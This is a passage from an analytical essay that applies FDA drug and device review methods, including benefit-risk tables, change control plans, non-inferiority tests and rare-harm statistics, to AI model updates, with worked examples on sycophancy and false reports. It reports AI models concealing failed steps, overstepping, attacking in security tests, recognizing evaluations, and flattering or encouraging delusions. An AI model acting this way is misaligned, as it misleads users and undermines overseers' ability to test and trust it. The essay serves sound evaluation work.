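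The general point is persuasive, but the exact thresholds depend on debatable assumptions, such as that half of the drugs in trials are effective. If 60% are effective, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer jumps to 51.2%, according to Montazerhodjat and Lo, and it would fall if fewer than half were. They suggest that the FDA could make a better estimate than 50% because it sees the evidence on many similar drugs.

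They also equate the harm of rejecting an effective drug with the full severity of the disease, as though the drug would have cured it. Many cancer drugs only prolong life by a few months. If a drug removes a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, rejecting it does about as much harm as the side effects of a useless one. Under their formula, the best threshold for a trial of the same size is then about 8%, which is still looser than the FDA's but far below 27.9%. Their single figure for side effects is also crude, because some drugs are far more toxic than others.

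If the threshold were loose enough to give a useless drug better than a one-in-four chance of passing, companies might also test more weak candidates, which would lower the share of effective drugs in trials. Doctors would have less reason to trust an approval, too. In the example of 200 drugs, 22% of those that pass at the looser threshold are useless, compared with 3% at the usual one.

Finally, the 2.5% figure applies to a single trial. When the FDA expected two successful trials, a useless drug had about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing both. With one trial, the chance is 1 in 40, though the FDA also wants confirmatory evidence. The agency's move to a single trial in 2026 therefore loosened the standard for many drugs without adjusting for severity as the economists had proposed.

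The FDA has since become more open to that adjustment. Its draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) still describes 2.5% as the usual limit in conventional trials. But for trials that use Bayesian statistics, which combine new results with earlier evidence, it allows sponsors to propose a criterion that minimizes expected loss. The loss can include the consequences of approving an ineffective drug and of rejecting an effective one.

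### How far the FDA relies on such numbers

For drugs, the FDA says these analyses may inform its decision but do not determine it. It expects its table and written reasoning to be enough in many cases, and finds further calculations most useful when the trade-offs are complex or the uncertainty is large. It also advises sponsors to specify the analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick weights that favour the product.

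The migraine example supports both the critics who want the FDA to use numerical weights and the agency's objection that these can be arbitrary. The result depends on a debatable weight, but the calculation also shows exactly where reviewers might disagree, which written reasoning rarely does. Two reviewers who disagree about the new drug can check whether one puts the weight on migraine days above 47% and the other below, and then look for evidence on that point.

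A stronger objection is that adding up scores assumes each harm is equally bad whatever else happens. A simple weighted sum would therefore understate the harm from faults that are worse together, such as GPT-6.1 Astra's overstepping and misreporting. Analysts can add a term for the interaction, but they have to notice it first, and each new term needs its own weight.

The break-even weight seems more useful than a total score. It requires estimates of the benefits and harms, which reviewers need anyway, and it keeps the value judgment visible.

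### Who could supply weights for an AI model

An AI company needs a weight for each false report to compare additional false reports with additional completed tasks. It could base that weight partly on records of damage, much as the economists used data on the burden of disease. Suppose a completed programming task saves a customer half an hour on average, and a false report conceals a failure that takes 20 hours to find and repair. One false report then cancels out the benefit of 40 completed tasks. Hours of work do not capture harms such as a customer's embarrassment or a stranger's lost medical record, but they give a starting point that others can check.

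Companies already collect many user ratings, but these are a poor source of weights because users who give an answer a thumbs-up usually don't know whether it is true. An agent that conceals a failed step may get the same rating as one that finished the job. The error is worse for sycophancy because flattery can raise the rating directly, as probably happened in the A/B test of GPT-4o. Collecting more ratings would reduce random error but not these biases.

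The FDA distinguishes patient-reported outcomes, which measure how patients feel and function, from preference information, which measures how much they value one result against another. A user's thumbs-up is closer to a patient-reported outcome, because it shows that the user liked an answer but not what they would give up to have an honest one.

A preference study might ask participants to choose between one version of an agent that completes 80 of 100 jobs and conceals a failure in one, and another that completes 88 and conceals failures in three. Someone who finds the two equally attractive treats four more completed jobs as making up for one more concealed failure. The researchers would vary the numbers, explain beforehand what harm a concealed failure could do, and check that participants had understood. They would also need separate results for different uses, since a false report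 could harm some users much less than others.

Sycophancy is harder to describe fairly. Few people will say they want a model to flatter them, yet many may enjoy it when it does. A company could test for this by asking users to rate answers from the old and new versions of a model, telling them what each answer left out or exaggerated, and asking them to rate the answers again. If the new version's ratings fall much further than the old version's, its advantage in ordinary ratings came partly from users not knowing about the omissions and exaggerations.

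The economists' reasoning about mistakes also applies to AI model releases. If releasing a bad update does four times as much harm as holding back a good one, the company should release an update only when it is more than 80% sure that the new version is better overall. In general, the required probability is the harm of releasing a bad update divided by the sum of the two harms. Users who keep a good current version lose little from a month's delay, so for most updates the required probability should be high.

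A survey of users would give no weight to harm to non-users, such as people whose records an AI agent loses, unless the researchers surveyed non-users too.

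## Testing a changed version against the one it replaces

Before an AI company can weigh an update's gains against its losses, it has to measure both against the version already in use. Medical device makers do this when they change a product, and FDA rules determine when they may rely on their own tests and when the agency must review the product again.

### When a changed device needs a new review

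A manufacturer with a 510(k) clearance must submit a new notification before it makes a major change to the device's intended use, or any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The manufacturer decides for itself whether a change meets this standard, with help from the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017). The standard covers good effects as well as bad ones, so a company that changes its software to get much better results for patients will probably need a new clearance even if it expects no new harm.

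Some changes usually need no clearance, such as fixes that only strengthen cybersecurity or only restore the software to its cleared specification. A change probably needs clearance if it creates a risk of serious injury that existing safeguards don't control, or if it could significantly affect how well the device works. A manufacturer that decides not to submit a change must still record it, and FDA inspectors can ask to see the records.

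If the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that a change could significantly affect safety, the manufacturer must submit it to the FDA even when its own tests go smoothly. It must reconsider a decision not to submit if testing produces unexpected results. The manufacturer must also assess simultaneous changes both separately and together, a sensible rule given how the changes in the GPT-4o update of April 2025 combined.

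The FDA warns that unintended effects are more likely when software lacks clear boundaries between its parts. A neural network has few such boundaries, because further training adjusts many of the numbers the model uses to answer questions on every subject. By this reasoning, nearly every retrained chat model would need a new review. Restoring an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, probably would not need one.

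When a manufacturer does submit, FDA reviewers decide whether the new device is "substantially equivalent" to its predicate. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

A common objection to judging products against their predecessors is that small accepted changes add up. The FDA's guidance partly addresses this by having manufacturers compare each modified device with the version the agency last cleared. For example, an infusion pump's alarm might sound within 10 seconds when the FDA clears it, and each software update might add one second. At the fifth update, the manufacturer would have to compare 15 seconds with the original 10, rather than with the 14 seconds of the version already in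 hospitals. If the total change could significantly affect safety, the manufacturer needs a new clearance.

But a new clearance resets the comparison. If the FDA clears the pump at 15 seconds, the manufacturer compares its next updates with the 15-second version. A long chain of clearances can therefore end in a device that reviewers would have rejected if they had compared it with the first.

### Changes agreed in advance

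Manufacturers may want to retrain AI-enabled devices often, and a new submission for each significant update would be slow. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, which lets the manufacturer make the changes in the plan without a new submission. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

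A plan has three parts, which the FDA's 2024 edition describes in detail. The manufacturer first lists the changes it intends to make. It then explains how it will develop, test and release each one, including the results a modified version must achieve. Last, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will control the risks.

For example, a company might sell software that examines photographs of moles and plan to retrain it on pictures from new phone cameras. Its plan could require each retrained version to detect at least 92% of melanomas and flag no more than 30% of harmless moles, on photographs not used for training. Under that plan, the company could release a version that detects 94% and flags 27%, but not one that detects 97% and flags 35%, even though many doctors might prefer the second. The company would probably have to submit that version to the FDA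 and argue that detecting more melanomas justifies flagging more harmless moles.

The FDA recommends that a manufacturer's plan for changing a device include a "limited number" of changes, each specific enough to test, according to FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025). Healthcare Dive reported that the changes must also stay within the device's intended use. A manufacturer that departs from its plan is generally selling an adulterated and misbranded device, which the FDA can seize. The agency also recommends that public documents summarize the planned changes, the tests and the required results.

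The law also protects against drift. If the predicate has a plan, the FDA must compare a new device with the predicate as it was before any changes under that plan. But once the agency has cleared a modified version in a later submission, that version can serve as a predicate.

An AI company could hardly describe an update to a general chat model as a few specific changes, but it could still set and publish the results the model must achieve before training it. If the developer of GPT-6.1 Astra had published a limit on false reports, the public would have known which requirement the model missed, and the developer would have found it harder to relax that limit for a more impressive model.

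### Generative AI devices and the TEMPO pilot

MedTech Dive reported that by September 2026 the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. A generative AI device can give different answers to the same question, and the range of possible questions is too large to test. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that the device may also change when its underlying model does. If a therapy app runs on another company's chat model, an update that makes the model more sycophantic could also make the app more sycophantic, even though the app's maker has changed nothing.

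In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate these devices. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, its discussion paper proposes a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on the training of doctors, in which a device would first take benchmark tests and then undergo clinical confirmation. Manufacturers might have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. Patients, health-care providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments, as Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

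The FDA is already trying a similar exchange in its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, which is open to some low-risk devices that patients use under a clinician's supervision within a new Medicare payment scheme. A manufacturer can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorization and the rules on informed consent and ethics review. In return, the manufacturer collects and reports data on how the device performs. The FDA may also want cautions on the label, and it expects the manufacturer to apply for authorization eventually.

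The FDA plans to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four areas: early heart, kidney and metabolic conditions, more advanced ones, chronic musculoskeletal pain, and depression or anxiety. On 22 July it announced the first, Dexcom, which has a programme for monitoring blood sugar (FDA, 2026). Three more companies had joined by 21 August. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* reports that two of the four products use generative AI. Cadence's product helps clinicians adjust blood-pressure medicines, and Limbic's is a voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy.

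FDA Law Blog's *You Better Move Fast* (2025) doubts that the FDA has the authority to exempt some devices from authorization while similar ones outside the pilot still need it. The Next Web's *The FDA just picked its first company to sell an unauthorised device* says it is unclear what will happen to a device, or to the patients using it, if the data prove inconclusive. Inconclusive data are quite possible, because without a comparison group, an improvement among Limbic's patients would not show that the voice agent helped.

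### Testing that a new version is not worse

Comparison groups are easy to arrange for AI models because a company can give the old and new versions the same test, but it can still misread the result. Suppose each version answers 200 questions, and the old one is honest in 90% of its answers and the new one in 86%. A conventional statistical test finds no significant difference, because chance could easily produce a four-point gap with so few questions. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences compatible with the results, runs from about 10 points worse to 2 points better. The test was therefore too small to show whether the new version is as honest as the old one.

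A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof, so that a new version fails unless the company can rule out a serious decline:

1. Before the test, the company chooses a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening it will still count as "not worse". In this example the margin is 2 percentage points.
2. It tests both versions and calculates the difference in honesty (new minus old) with a 95% confidence interval.
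3. The new version passes only if the whole interval lies above −2 points.

The interval is approximately

difference ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two versions' shares of honest answers and n is the number of test items for each.

With 4,700 items per version, suppose the old version scores 90.0% and the new one 89.5%. The interval runs from −1.7 to +0.7 points, so the new version passes. If the new version scores 88.9%, the interval runs from −2.3 to +0.1 and it fails, although a conventional test would again find no significant difference. The company has to choose the margin beforehand because anyone who has seen the second result can find reasons to prefer a margin of 2.5 points, which would let the new version pass.

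The figure of 4,700 comes from two error rates. A version that is really 2 points worse should pass only 2.5% of the time, which gives the 1.96 in the formula below. A version that is exactly as honest as the old one should pass 90% of the time, which gives the 1.28. This second figure is the test's power. If both versions are honest in 90% of answers, then

items per version = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.02² ≈ 4,700

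Halving the margin quadruples the number of items:

| Margin | Items needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 760 |
| 2 points | 4,700 |
| 1 point | 18,900 |
| 0.5 points | 75,700 |

The test items have to be independent. If a company writes 50 situations and rewords each of them 94 times, it has 4,700 prompts but not much more information than 50 would give. The company can use fewer items if it gives both versions the same ones and compares their answers item by item. If the versions differ in honesty on only 8% of items, about 2,100 items are enough.

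A 2-point margin may also be far too wide. In the previous section's example, one false report cancelled out 40 completed tasks. By that measure, 0.2 more false reports per 100 jobs would cancel out the benefit of completing 8 more jobs per 100. If about 1% of the old version's reports are false, a test with a 0.2-point margin requires about 52,000 jobs for each version. A company that chooses a 2-point margin because it can afford that test is basing the amount of dishonesty it accepts on its budget.

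A non-inferiority test is easier to pass when it is badly designed or carried out. If many patients in a drug trial forget their pills, two drugs can look alike even if one works better. Similarly, if the honesty questions are so easy that almost any model answers them truthfully, a dishonest update will match its predecessor. A company can guard against this by also testing a model it knows has the fault. For a sycophancy test, OpenAI could use the GPT-4o version it withdrew in April 2025. If that model scores about as well as the others, the test can't detect sycophancy, and passing it is not evidence that the update is as good as its predecessor in that respect.

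### How honesty can drift down

A version can pass a non-inferiority test and still be worse. Suppose every update makes a model half a point less honest, starting from 90%, and the company tests each one with 4,700 fresh items per version and a 2-point margin. The chance of passing depends on which earlier version it uses as the comparator:

| Update | True honesty | Chance of passing against the previous version | Chance of passing against the original version |
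|---|---|---|---|
| First | 89.5% | 67% | 67% |
| Second | 89.0% | 65% | 35% |
| Third | 88.5% | 63% | 12% |
| Fourth | 88.0% | 62% | 2.5% |

When each update is tested against the previous version, the chance hardly falls, because the loss is always half a point. After ten such updates, the model would be honest in 85% of its answers. At GPT-4o's pace of about five major updates a year, the decline would take two years.

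A larger test does not solve the problem. With 20,000 items for each version, all four updates would have a more than 99% chance of passing against their predecessors, because the company could be confident that each loss was smaller than 2 points. The fourth update would still pass only 2.5% of the time against the original version.

The company should therefore compare every candidate with both the current version and a fixed earlier one. Comparing it with the current version shows what customers would lose in this release, while comparing it with the fixed version shows how much they have already lost. For example, if OpenAI compared its next model only with GPT-6.2 Astra, the new model could leave out as many known obstacles as Astra does without counting as a regression.

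The fixed version needs to be a good one, since a model that is honest in 60% of answers makes a poor standard. It makes sense to replace it when a later version proves clearly more honest, but never with a less honest one. The FDA's rule for modified devices doesn't prevent a worse replacement, so a new clearance can lower the standard as well as raise it. The highest-scoring of several versions probably owes part of its score to luck, so a company should measure it again with new items before making it the standard.

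A worse model can also pass if the company makes repeated attempts. Suppose a company trains ten candidates that are all 2 points less honest than the fixed version, and releases the first that passes. Each has a 2.5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 22%. Drug sponsors must tell the FDA about their unfavourable trials, which makes repeated attempts harder to hide. An AI company could publish the number of candidates it tested and retest the one it chose on new items.

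### Ruling out rare harms

Some harms are so rare that a test of several thousand items will probably contain none. Natalizumab's trials missed PML because no cases appeared among about 1,100 multiple sclerosis patients.

If a harm occurs with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p,

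(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

For natalizumab, the upper limit was 3/1,100, or about 1 in 370. Researchers soon afterwards found a risk of about 1 in 1,000, well below that limit.

To rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 conversations, a company needs about 300,000 conversations with no case of the harm, or about 470,000 with one case. Even at that rate, ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users of April 2025 would have had 5,000 cases a week if each had one conversation. Showing that a new version has not doubled a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes roughly 3 million conversations with each version.

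The calculation also assumes that the company recognizes every harmful conversation. If the software that checks the conversations misses half of the harmful ones, the company needs twice as many conversations. And 300,000 test conversations are informative only if they resemble real use. The FDA notes that software failures tend to be systematic, so traditional statistics cannot give their probability. When the probability of harm is unknown, the FDA advises manufacturers to estimate the risk from the severity alone. Chat models are less predictable than ordinary software, but some of their faults are also systematic. A particular phrasing may trigger a fault almost every time, and a test without that phrasing will not find it.

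Targeted tests can greatly reduce the number of conversations needed. Suppose a model encourages self-harm only when users show signs of distress, as they do in 1,500 of every million conversations. An overall rate of 1 in 100,000 then means 1 in 150 among distressed users, and the company can rule out a rate that high with about 450 conversations involving such users. To design these tests, the company must know where the harm occurs. Doctors learned this for PML only after years of use, and an AI company will also need monitoring after release to find the harms it did not think to test for.

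### Do honesty and sycophancy tests predict behaviour in use?

These calculations are all about test scores, but users care how the model behaves when they use it. A test score is therefore a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. The FDA usually wants direct measurements of a device's benefit, but it sometimes accepts "validated surrogate endpoints".

Surrogates need validation because even a plausible one can be badly misleading. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were associated with sudden death. Two of these drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but a large trial in the late 1980s found that patients taking them died more often than patients on a placebo.

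To validate an honesty test in the same way, a company would have to show that changes in the score predict changes in how often the model makes false reports in real use. It could record the predicted change for ten updates, say, and audit a random sample of real jobs from before and after each release. If the score rose when false reports became rarer and fell when they became more common, the company would have some reason to trust the test on the eleventh update. OpenAI's release documents for the four models in this comparison contain no such record, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly discouraging.

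GPT-4o's good scores for general behaviour did not predict its sycophancy, though OpenAI had not tested for that fault directly.

GPT-6 Astra is a harder case, because it did better than its predecessor in OpenAI's programming simulation but attacked more often than earlier models in the AI Security Institute's tests. The first result probably matters more to a programmer who wants routine repairs, and the second should worry a company that gives an agent access to its network. Neither result supports a single score for how well the model behaves.

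Astra also often appeared to detect the institute's simulations, and recognition of this kind can produce a false improvement. In the following invented example, both versions are honest in 95% of answers when they recognize a test:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of test items it recognizes | 30% | 60% |
| Honesty when it recognizes a test | 95% | 95% |
| Honesty when it does not, as in real use | 85% | 82% |
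| **Test score** | **88.0%** | **89.8%** |

The new version scores 1.8 points higher on the test but is 3 points less honest with users. With 4,700 items for each version, it would easily pass the non-inferiority test. The confidence interval would suggest a real improvement, and adding items would only make the company more confident in that wrong conclusion.

Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better, however, since Astra attacked even in simulations it appeared to detect. A model might even behave worse in a test if it treats the simulation as a game with no victims. Signs of recognition therefore make the score less reliable, but a company cannot correct for them by subtracting a few points, because it does not know whether the score is too high or too low.

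One remedy is to compare the versions only on items where neither shows signs of recognizing the test. But staff would look for those signs largely in the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI found less reliable for monitoring in GPT-6 Astra than before. The remaining items may also be unusually simple, because elaborate scenarios are easier to recognize as tests. I expect tests built from real past jobs, as in OpenAI's programming simulation, to do better, although they can only cover situations that have already come up.

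Sycophancy tests can also miss the more harmful kinds of flattery. In a typical test, researchers might have a user state a wrong answer to a mathematics problem and check whether the model agrees. That is easy to score, but a model that corrects arithmetic may still praise a reckless business plan, which has no answer key. A company that trains its models to pass the arithmetic test could improve the score without making them any less likely to praise bad plans. Even an accurate count of flattering answers doesn't measure how flattery affects people, which requires trials with human participants.

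Under the FDA's proposal for generative AI devices, an assessment starts with benchmarks, followed by clinical confirmation. An AI company could similarly follow its benchmarks with a small release to volunteers, provided that it audits what the model did instead of asking the volunteers whether they liked it.

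## A worked assessment of a more capable but less honest model

A company may know from its tests that an update completes more work but flatters more users. To weigh the two, it also needs to know what flattery does to people and what the extra work is worth to them. Researchers have measured the effects of flattery in several large experiments since 2025, and one also compared how useful people found an older and a newer model.

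### What sycophantic answers do to people

Quarrels are a good test of sycophancy because the user usually gives only one side of the story. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied quarrels in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. After eight exchanges, those with the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more "in the right". They were also about 10% less willing to apologize or make amends, a difference of half a point on a seven-point scale.

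The other two experiments used imaginary disputes in which members of an online forum had judged the participant's side to be wrong. A single sycophantic reply reduced willingness to make amends by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI rather than a person did not reduce these effects.

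An update would probably have a smaller effect than these experiments found, because they compared a model that endorses with one that disapproves, and few updates replace a sternly critical model. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral model because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The measured differences therefore include both the harm of flattery and the benefit of hearing criticism.

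In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did use a neutral model. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic model did not make participants blame the other person more, or see that person's point of view less well, than a conversation with the neutral model did.

Their longest experiment found a small effect. It split 1,364 participants into four groups for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal problems in 12 sessions with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, and the fourth had no AI. Those with the sycophantic model were less satisfied with their real-world social contacts than those with the neutral one, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. With a difference of this size, roughly 58% of the neutral group would be more satisfied than the average person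 in the sycophantic group. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Three weeks is too short to tell whether the effect would grow or level off.

Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that even sycophantic advice can help. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger, and how much tax someone owes. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes. The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning.

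The chatbot brought the decisions of participants leaning in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, and it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer. Participants would have ended up further apart if they had taken the chatbot's flattering answers at face value, and 82% of the 249 researchers who made predictions beforehand expected the gap to widen. It probably narrowed because a flattering answer can still contain facts and objections the user had not considered.

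In another condition, Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to make participants feel confident in their leaning. The share of considerations supporting that leaning rose to 77%, and nearly all the convergence disappeared. This comparison between two degrees of sycophancy resembles a model update more closely than the other experiments do. It suggests that a more sycophantic version can remove much of the value of advice without leaving users worse off than if they had asked nobody. But the increase in sycophancy was larger than most updates would bring, since none of 102 other models was as sycophantic as the instructed chatbot.

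Experiments on beliefs point in a similar direction. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Conlon and Schwardmann say that standard models had no effect on attitudes, but models explicitly told to be sycophantic sometimes did. They also cite *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) as evidence that AI may strengthen people's tendency to look for confirmation. In that study, 557 people tried to discover a rule with a chatbot's feedback.

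### Reliance on advice, and delusions

Bad advice does most of its harm when people act on it. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people in the UK to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of these participants reported having followed the model's advice, as did 62% of those with very severe problems. In a control group that had talked about hobbies, 60% also reported following the chatbot's advice, which makes the 75% figure less striking. Discussing a personal problem brought no lasting gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies.

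People's own judgment offers only partial protection against sycophantic advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized models, cites an experiment in which few participants adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly, but a sycophantic answer can be well argued.

The evidence is mixed on whether flattery makes people rely on a model more. In two of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants were 13% more inclined to return to the sycophantic model. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three models, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. After three weeks, users of such a model were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. But in the experiment on economic decisions, participants slightly preferred the less sycophantic chatbot, perhaps because they wanted to get the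 answer right rather than feel understood.

The most severe reported harms involve delusions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) summarizes press reports of ChatGPT encouraging them. In one case, the chatbot advised a man to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medicine and to take more ketamine. Another man, who had bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, died after charging at police officers with a knife. These reports justify taking the danger seriously, but they cannot show how common such cases are or how many of the people would have become ill anyway.

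United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model of how a delusion could develop. A user suggests a pattern in stock prices and the chatbot agrees. The user becomes more confident and suggests a bolder version, the chatbot agrees again, and the cycle continues. In the model, this can happen even to someone who weighs all evidence perfectly rationally. This suggests that healthy people could be at risk too, but the article doesn't estimate how many are.

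### What a more capable model is worth to users

The experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann also gives some idea of what users gain from an upgrade. They randomly assigned each conversation to GPT-4o (May 2024) or GPT-5.2 (December 2025) without telling participants which model they had. Participants rated the newer model 0.18 points more useful on a five-point scale and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again.

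That is a small gain for a year and a half of progress. The test probably understates the improvement, because a three-minute chat about a simple decision gives a model little chance to use abilities such as working for hours on a program. Like a thumbs-up, the ratings also measure only what people thought of the conversation.

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a large user study in which chatbots were less helpful than search engines to members of the public making medical decisions. An AI company therefore cannot assume that a more capable model's six-point gain on a test will benefit users by the same amount.

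Economists have also studied how AI assistants affect productivity. A trial that compares workers with and without an assistant measures the value of having one at all, which is much larger than the value of replacing one version with the next. To assess an update, a company needs to measure the difference between the two versions, preferably in hours saved on real jobs.

The evidence on harm has a similar gap. These experiments mostly measured feelings, intentions and choices within minutes of a conversation, and the longest lasted three weeks. They did not track whether people lost jobs or friendships after following a sycophantic answer. Researchers also used instructions to make the models more or less sycophantic, so the differences between them were much larger than a few percentage points. Anyone assessing a real update today has to fill these gaps with assumptions.

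### An invented update in the FDA's table

Suppose a company has an update that is better at work tasks but more likely to endorse bad plans. A wrongful endorsement here means that the model approves of something a well-informed and disinterested friend would advise against, such as quitting a job with no savings. The FDA's table for drugs can organize the evidence. All the figures in it are invented:

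| | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of condition (what users need) | Of every million conversations, 300,000 are work tasks and 100,000 seek personal advice. | A failed task usually costs time. Bad advice can cost a job or a marriage. |
| Current treatment options (the current version) | The current version completes 70% of work tasks and wrongly endorses the user's plan in 10% of advice conversations. | Users already have a useful model, so the need for a new one is not urgent. |
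| Benefit | The update completes 76% of work tasks, or 18,000 more. The time saved per task is uncertain. | The benefit is real and widespread but small for each user. |
| Risk and risk management | The update wrongly endorses the user's plan in 13% of advice conversations, or 3,000 more. Perhaps 1 in 100 of these has serious consequences, or 30 more. | The harm is severe for a few people, who may not recognize its cause. The company could keep the current version for advice. |

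The other 600,000 conversations are equally good with both versions. If the company had set a non-inferiority margin of 2 points for wrongful endorsements, the update would fail without any weighing of benefits against risks. The calculation below assumes the company is willing to trade some honesty for ability.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) provides a rough check on the advice figures. In a large sample of conversations with Claude, about 6% of users sought personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, and in 25% of those about relationships. The invented 10% figures for advice-seeking and wrongful endorsement are therefore plausible but probably somewhat high, since not every sycophantic answer endorses a bad plan.

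### The break-even weights

The calculation of net benefit needs a weight for each wrongful endorsement, measured in completed tasks:

net benefit = 18,000 − weight × 3,000

The update is favourable only if one wrongful endorsement has a weight of less than 18,000 / 3,000 = 6 completed tasks. If each task saves half an hour, six tasks save three hours.

Most wrongful endorsements probably do little harm, because the user ignores the answer or the plan turns out well. The company could therefore count only the 30 serious cases:

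net benefit = 18,000 − weight × 30

The break-even weight is now 600 completed tasks, which save 300 hours, or about seven and a half weeks of full-time work. The two results are consistent. If 99 in 100 endorsements do no harm and the remaining one counts for 600 tasks, the average weight is six tasks per endorsement.

Giving the other 2,970 endorsements no weight favors the update. The experiments on quarrels suggest that some of them will leave a friend without an apology. If each endorsement cancels the benefit of one completed task, the break-even weight of a serious case falls from 600 to about 500. If each cancels the benefit of three, it falls to about 300.

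People can at least discuss whether losing a job is worse than losing 300 hours of work, though the question is hard. Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, both ignore the minor cases. Ana thinks a serious case is as bad as losing 400 completed tasks, or five weeks of work. She calculates a net benefit of 18,000 − 400 × 30 = 6,000 tasks per million conversations, so she would release the update. Ben puts the weight at 1,000 tasks, or about three months of work. He gets 18,000 − 1,000 × 30 = −12,000, so he would refuse.

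### Which assumption reverses the verdict

The break-even weight depends on five figures besides the value of a task. The next table changes one at a time and leaves the others as they were:

| Assumption | Range | Break-even weight of a serious case |
|---|---|---|
| Work tasks per million conversations | 250,000 to 350,000 | 500 to 700 |
| Rise in completed work tasks | 5 to 7 points | 500 to 700 |
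| Advice conversations per million | 120,000 to 80,000 | 500 to 750 |
| Rise in wrongful endorsements | 4 to 2 points | 450 to 900 |
| Share of these with serious consequences | 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000 | 120 to 6,000 |

In the first four rows, the break-even weight stays above Ana's 400 and below Ben's 1,000, so neither would change their mind. The last row can reverse either verdict. Ana should refuse the update if 1 in 20 wrongful endorsements has serious consequences, and Ben should release it if only 1 in 1,000 does.

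The share of serious cases matters most because it is the least certain of the five figures, although doubling any of them changes the break-even weight by a factor of two. The company can count its work tasks and advice conversations, and with 7,800 test conversations for each version it can measure the rise in wrongful endorsements to within about one point. But the share of serious cases depends on what happens to users afterwards, which no test of the model's answers can show. Anthropic acknowledges that its own data have this limit, because transcripts end before the user acts.

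The findings of Luettgau and colleagues help break the 1 in 100 assumption into parts. Suppose 75% of people act on a wrongful endorsement, as in their study, but half of those would have done so anyway. The endorsement then changes what about 37% of people do. To reach 1 in 100 overall, about 1 in 37 of these changed decisions must end badly. That rate seems possible for decisions about medication or resigning from a job, but too high for what to text a friend.

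In the same study, 22 of the 2,302 participants, or 0.96%, would have received at least one potentially harmful reply without the researchers' safety filter. The closeness of this figure to 1 in 100 is a coincidence and does not directly support the calculation, which depends on the share of wrongful endorsements that lead to serious harm, not the share of people who would have encountered a potentially harmful reply.

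The company could measure the harm by randomly assigning users to the two versions and asking them later, with their consent, what happened. In the example, serious cases due to wrongful endorsements would rise from 100 to 130 per 100,000 advice conversations. The company would need to follow about 270,000 people with each version, one conversation each, to have a 90% chance of detecting that rise. The real number would be much larger, because this figure ignores people who lose a job or a partner for other reasons. A more practical study might follow only users who asked about high-stakes decisions, where serious cases are more common.

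The benefit is also less certain than it appears in the table. Some users whose task fails will ask again and succeed. If half of the 18,000 additional tasks would have been finished on a second attempt with the current version, only 9,000 count in full, and the break-even weight falls to about 300. Ana would then refuse the update. The company can easily count retries, unlike the consequences of advice. Errors in the two estimates can also combine. If completed tasks rise by 5 points and wrongful endorsements by 4, the break-even weight is 375, just below Ana's.

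### Four options

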